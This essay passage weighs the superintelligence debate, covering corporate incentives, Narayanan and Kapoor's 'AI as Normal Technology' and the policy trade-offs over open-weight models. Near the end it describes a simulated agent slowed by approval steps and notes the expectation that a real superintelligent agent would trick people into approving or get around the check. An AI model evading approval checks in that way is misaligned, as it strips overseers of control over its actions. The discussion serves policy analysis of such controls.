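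El Louadi adds that the largest companies can present themselves as the only ones able to keep AI safe, and so escape rules on competition and privacy. He quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who says a few companies are gathering unprecedented power while "science-fiction scenarios" occupy the public.

Most of the evidence for this charge shows that companies could benefit from talk of superintelligence, not that they don't believe it. There is better evidence that belief has sped up the race. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If so, Yudkowsky, who did most to warn against superintelligence, also helped to launch two of the companies trying to build it. When several companies believe that the winner will take everything, each can justify rushing by pointing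 to the others.

Other warnings have come from people with money to lose. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not enforce such terms. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction. He has pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, published the day the company listed on the stock market. Hinton and Bengio, who signed the September warning about an intelligence explosion, do not run companies that would profit from the hype.

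Zvi's *AI #197* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has set out five things that AI legislation should include. His support for regulation fits both sincere fear and self-interest, because strict rules would restrain his own company but could also ruin smaller companies that can't afford to comply. Sacrifices like Kokotajlo's show that some of the fear is sincere, though it may still be mistaken.

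### AI as normal technology

Critics who want people to stop planning for a singularity need another account of where AI is heading. The most influential one is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that people can keep control of AI as a tool and that it will transform society over decades. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity.

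They argue mainly that a new capability changes little until people use it. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can happen only so quickly. Factories got little benefit from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until owners rebuilt the factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

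Safety concerns slow adoption further, and hospitals have good reason to be cautious. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew.

According to a 2025 guide in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, recursive self-improvement would not remove these limits, because an AI cannot overcome obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor also think power matters more than intelligence, and that in most fields people with AI tools will remain about as capable as AI alone. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against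 their own interests. These predictions are welcome because they can be proved wrong, though people could disagree about whether the second had failed. If an AI talked people into giving to charity, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people often do so willingly.

The account is convincing about hospitals and factories, and it fits the slow and uneven effects on employment so far. It is less convincing about AI companies, which have adopted AI very quickly. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, and no regulator or cautious customer is slowing adoption there. The guide also called the field "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, but that claim looks less secure since METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

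The guide also states that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample, because it happened during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ordinary security would have stopped it. That may be true, but then the precautions have to begin before deployment.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the labour market but not their view of the dangers. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), concedes that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their case on safety therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders as much as it helps attackers. *AI is not normal technology* makes the more general objection that AI's effects can be gradual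 at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

### Policies that could backfire

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that preparing for a superintelligence could make ordinary harms worse. A government that expects one will want few organisations to have powerful AI, so it may license developers and ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These restrictions would give the remaining companies more market power and leave thousands of applications dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all. Outside researchers would also lose the access they need to find such flaws.

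They also think the restrictions would have to keep tightening. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the methods for building AI are widely known and rivals catch up within months. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. It later gave up most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

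Their alternative is resilience, the ability to withstand harm wherever it comes from. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, pay people to report security holes, and help hospitals and schools defend their computers. These measures would be useful even if AI never improved again, but they may not be enough against a system that plans around them. The encryption example is reassuring only because the feared harm turned out to be bearable. The comparison with uranium also understates how far AI can be controlled, since the largest training runs are still hard to hide. A limit on those runs would be easier to enforce than a ban on every dangerous capability.

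### Rules that serve both concerns

Present and future harms are connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's systems can make other catastrophes more likely by damaging society and politics. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust any news source would cope badly with a pandemic, even one that AI did not help cause.

Many rules would also help in either case. Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency, incident reporting, early warning systems and whistleblower protection. In 2025 they were working with the *AI 2027* team, whose forecast they reject, on a joint statement of what both sides accept.

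Limits on what an AI agent may do without permission are another example, because they protect a company's data from an agent's mistakes as well as from deliberate deception. In a simulation by Luuk, a superintelligent agent finished a digital task 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps required slow approval. The simulated agent had no way to trick anyone into approving a step or to get around the check, though Vinge expected a real one to do so.

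The two concerns still conflict over open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour releasing them, because competition limits the power of large companies and defenders need good tools. They acknowledge that releasing them could make a superintelligence harder to control. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, whereas a government can break up a monopoly years after it forms.
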